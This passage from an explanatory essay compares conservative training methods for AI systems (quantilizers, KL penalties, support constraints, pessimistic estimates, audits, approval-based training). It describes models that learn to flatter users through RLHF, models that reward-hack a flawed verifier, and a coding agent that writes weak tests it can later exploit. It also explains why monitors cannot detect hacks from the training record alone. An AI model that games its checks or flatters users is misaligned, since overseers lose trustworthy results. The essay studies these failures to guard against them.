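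A second reply is that the examples needn't all be good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple chosen at random is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. But if the proxy reward overrates the rotten apple, a more selective quantilizer is more likely to pick it. *Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of where to get the trusted heap.

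### Likeness measured by probability

A KL penalty discourages unusual outputs without excluding any, so strictly speaking it fails the second premise, though a support constraint does exclude some. Both are open to the objection that they measure likeness by the probability of an output, whereas a conservative concept would compare the features of the outcome.

Probability can be a poor measure of likeness even when the learner knows it exactly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the density of continuous data depends on how one describes them. Suppose a robot's recorded pushes range in strength from 0 to 1, with density $2a$ at strength $a$, so weak pushes are rare. A support constraint with a density threshold of 0.5 forbids pushes weaker than 0.25. If the engineers had recorded the square of the strength, the same pushes would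 have a density of 1 everywhere, and the same threshold would forbid none of them.

A probability threshold also works badly for whole responses from a language model, because a long response is improbable even when it is ordinary. An ordinary summary of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, while a bizarre reply of three tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of one in a million. Any threshold that forbids the reply also forbids the summary. The KL penalty avoids both problems because it uses the ratio of two policies' probabilities. This ratio does not depend on the units, and a long response incurs no penalty if both policies are equally likely to write it.

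A defender can reply that improbable outputs and strange outcomes usually go together. People rarely recommend insane plans, so a model of what people write gives such plans a low probability. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* considers whether this explains why language models seldom propose the bizarre solutions that older game-playing systems often found. Its example is a grandmother in a burning house. If training has taught a model that carrying her out the front door is good and leaving her inside is bad, the model will generally not blow up the house to get her out faster, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

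The reply holds to the extent that the outcome is visible in the output. The post's author would rather limit change in the distribution of outcomes than in the distribution of actions. A reader adds that the KL term seems to work sentence by sentence, so it prevents gibberish but still allows a model to write long, graceful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. Penalties on occupancy measures come closer to what the post's author wanted, because they also cover the situations that actions lead to.

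Closeness also holds only where somebody measured it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to show what a KL bound establishes. If the average KL divergence is at most $\bar\kappa$, then the average of any score $h$ between 0 and 1 can change by at most

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h] \right| \le \sqrt{\bar\kappa / 2}$$

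With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the share of unsafe responses can rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound no longer constrains anything. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt on which the divergence was measured, so a training penalty that covers one prompt format gives no bound for plain chat. Some changes to a network's parameters barely affect the measured divergence, even when they are large.

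### Flattery

The premise that typical behaviour is acceptable fails most clearly for *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what KL-penalized training does to it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting responses. Since the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales,

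$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \frac{m_1}{m_0} \times \text{odds of agreeing before}$$

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 1 point higher than every correcting one. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^2$, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always agrees. If the reference model agreed only 0.1% of the time, the trained model would agree 0.7% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. Agreement can also increase when agreeing responses score lower on average than correcting ones, because at a small $\beta$ a few agreeing responses with very high scores can gain more probability than the other agreeing responses lose.

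Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts made flattery more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The bias probably comes from human labellers, who tend to prefer answers that support the user's view. This also weakens the reply that human selection turns samples into good examples.

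One defence of the premise is that familiar faults are survivable. People have always flattered each other, and the 2016 researchers worried more about molecular smileys than about ordinary human failings. This is a fair point about novel catastrophes, but it is less reassuring when optimization makes a fault that appeared in 20% of cases appear in nearly all of them.

Designers can also correct the known fault directly. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that stops flattery from growing while keeping the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum. It subtracts $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of each agreeing response to a prompt that expresses a false belief. In the example, this subtracts 1 point, and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. So even the ideal correction leaves the reference model's own flattery in place. It also needs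 a reliable detector of agreement, and the model might learn during training to exploit the detector's errors.

### Four hard cases

Four cases show the differences between the methods more clearly than the general argument does. In the first, a baking assistant writes the same recipe twice, and one of the loaves is made with flour from a contaminated sack. In the second, a navigation assistant gives each of 50,000 drivers the directions a helpful local would give, and sends them all down the same side street at once. The third case is flattery, and the fourth is an excellent answer that the reference model would write once in a million attempts.

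| Case | Conservative concept | KL penalty | Support constraint | Pessimistic value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated flour | rejects the loaf if its model of the world includes the poison | no effect | allows it | lowers it only if the records tell the flours apart |
| 50,000 drivers | rejects the blocked street | no effect | allows each direction | lowers it only if the estimate covers the whole street |
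| Flattery | admits it if the approved examples contain it | keeps it, and amplifies it if it scores well | allows it | hardly lowers it |
| Rare excellent answer | rejects it, or asks a person | allows it if the score is high enough | forbids it | lowers it until there are more data |

The two recipes are the same text, so no measure of the text can separate them. A pessimistic learner might separate them by luck, if its records list the supplier and include only a few loaves made with that supplier's flour. If the records list only "flour" and cover a million loaves, the learner's allowance for error is negligible. A conservative concept doesn't help either, because a system can't draw a boundary around what is in the sack without information about it.

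In the navigation case, the policy can equal the reference policy. The KL divergence is then zero for each driver and in total, and an occupancy measure calculated separately for each trip doesn't change either. If the system predicted the combined effect, a conservative concept of a successful journey would exclude it, because none of the concept's examples includes 50,000 cars in a side street. Conservative planning that only checked for unusual steps would allow the plan.

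The conservative concept has the least advantage against flattery. If labellers approved flattering answers, a narrow boundary around the approved answers includes flattery. A support constraint and a pessimistic estimate don't prevent it either, because flattery is common in the data, as the harmful dose was in the hospital records.

The KL penalty does best on the excellent answer, for the same reason that it does badly on strange ones. If a conservative concept flagged the answer, a person could decide whether it is brilliant or just bizarre. That works for a proof that an expert can check in an afternoon, but much less well for a plan whose results nobody will see for years.

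### What a flawed checker can't reveal

If the reward accepts some wrong answers, developers can't in general notice the errors from the training run itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026). RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model against an automatic checker called a verifier. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

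A verifier might accept two answers to a problem, A and B, and reject everything else. One is correct and the other is a hack, but the verifier gives the same scores whichever is correct. With the same random choices, the model would therefore write the same responses, earn the same rewards and make the same updates in either case, however long training lasts.

Nothing computed from the record can distinguish the worlds, so any method of deciding whether A is correct will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. A monitor can't establish that hacks exist, because the record would be the same in a third world where both answers are correct. No correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, since making B less likely helps in the first world but does harm in the second.

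Adding a KL penalty does not change this argument, because the penalty depends on the policy and the reference policy, which are the same in both worlds. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't indicate which direction is right.

The limit on distance is also weak at the usual settings. Moya and colleagues show that if training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds $(1 - p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts at the start. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of hacking to

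$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - p_0}{2\beta}}$$

If $p_0$ is 0.3, $\beta$ must be at least 35 to guarantee that hacking rises by no more than 10 percentage points. When $\beta$ is below 0.35, the bound exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The experiments on recent language models used weights between 0.001 and 0.1. A small penalty may still help on a particular task, as it did against the invented HTML tags, but this theorem does not guarantee that it will.

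Audits do add information, because each one reveals whether an accepted response is correct. In the example, a single audit of A rules out one of the two worlds. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training step. They find the change to the network's parameters that would make the audited hacks less likely, then remove the part that would affect how fast the verifier's overall acceptance rate is rising. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

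Their guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack the policy produces, and the correction to outweigh the verifier's pull toward hacks. Partial audits can be enough if they push the policy in roughly the right direction, and a small experiment suggests they sometimes do. A language model with half a billion parameters had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, while the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and the wrong beginning. Ordinary training raised acceptance to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2%. All the hacks were of one kind, which the team had planted by fine-tuning the model on examples. A real model that hacks in many ways would probably need more varied audits.

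### Would a conservative concept escape?

The theorem covers methods whose only evidence about correctness is the verifier. A conservative concept also uses positive examples that somebody labelled, and those labels are in effect audits. It further assumes that new cases close enough to the examples are acceptable. Moya and colleagues accept that this kind of knowledge can rule out one of the worlds their proof compares, in which case the proof no longer applies.

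If answer A looks like the approved examples and answer B looks like nothing anyone has approved, the assumption rules out the possibility that B is correct and A is a hack. A conservative concept therefore favours A, and this is the right choice if the assumption is true. If A is flattery, the assumption is false and the concept favours the wrong answer with high confidence. If the positive examples are only responses that the flawed verifier accepted, they add no information that could correct the verifier's errors.

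A defender of the KL penalty can argue the same way. If the designers have good reason to think that the reference policy seldom hacks, the probabilities it assigns are evidence about which accepted answers are correct. That evidence comes from whoever selected the reference policy's training data, and the penalty only preserves it. Both methods therefore rely on typical cases being acceptable. This assumption is better justified for the conservative concept, because its examples have labels and it compares outcomes by their features.

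A system can also avoid the theorem's limit by being cautious, which requires no information about correctness. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of fewer hacks *with no loss of correct answers*, and a system that refused every request would produce no hacks. A conservative concept incurs some of this loss when it excludes good sandwiches. Flagging unclear cases recovers part of the loss, because each flag is a request for a person to audit the case. Moya and colleagues chose responses to audit at random, whereas a system that flagged cases where its hypotheses disagreed would use audits where they were most informative.

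### What caution costs

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considers agents that optimize less strongly when they run, such as quantilizers and *satisficers*, which take the first option that is good enough. It doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the drawbacks, because this approach restricts the agent's planning and execution as much on harmless tasks as on dangerous ones. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, though Carey's imitation of high-scoring game recordings is one small attempt.

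DeepMind doesn't mention KL penalties in its judgement. These penalties act during training and have been practical enough for most RLHF to include them. The judgement applies to conservative concepts only indirectly. A system with a conservative concept of a burrito can still search without limit among ordinary burritos, so the concept mainly hinders tasks that call for something unusual. But this drawback would grow with the system's abilities. Arbital suggests that a sufficiently conservative system might keep using options like the approved ones even after many new kinds of plans became possible. That restriction is the intended protection, but it would also keep the system from making many of the discoveries people want from advanced AI.

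How much performance a conservative method gives up depends on what it protects against. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two kinds of pessimism about a learned reward. One protects the policy's worst-case value, and the other protects against *regret*, the gap between the policy and the best policy under the same reward.

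Suppose two responses have proxy rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the true rewards may differ from these by up to 0.6 in total. A learner that maximizes its worst-case value chooses each response half the time, because the error could fall entirely on whichever one it favours. A learner that minimizes its worst-case regret chooses the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, because overestimating that response causes regret only if the other one is actually better. The paper proves that when the proxy ranks responses correctly, minimizing regret earns at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case value, which was consistently too pessimistic in the paper's experiments.

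The same paper calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge. The penalty only shrinks the region in which a faulty proxy is maximized, so the paper recommends correcting the reward instead. Moya and colleagues' result limits when that advice can be applied, because a correction requires information, which here comes from an assumption about how large the reward's errors could be.

DeepMind also discusses regret, and expects its purest forms to be expensive but open to improvement. The alternative it had seen tested in a frontier system is *myopic training with approval*, in which an overseer rewards steps that look sensible in advance and the system isn't trained on the long-run results of its actions. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests might learn to write weak ones that it can later exploit. An overseer who approves only tests that look useful removes this incentive, even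 if they don't notice the exploit. This resembles conservative planning, but relies on a person's judgement of each step rather than the step's similarity to earlier plans.

Whether any of these limits is worthwhile depends on the size of the disaster it prevents and how often that disaster would otherwise happen. A limit that reduces the value of every task by 5% is worthwhile if it prevents a loss worth 1,000 tasks that would otherwise happen more than once in 20,000 tasks. DeepMind's conclusion about optimizing less strongly was an expectation, since almost nobody had tried these methods in frontier systems. *Embedded Agency* warns that as designers make a quantilizer optimize more strongly, its performance seems to improve while the risk grows, until it fails, possibly suddenly. Designers can't see that risk in the verifier's record. A developer who sets a limit's strength by watching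 the training reward will see the lost reward on every run but may never see the disasters the limit prevents.
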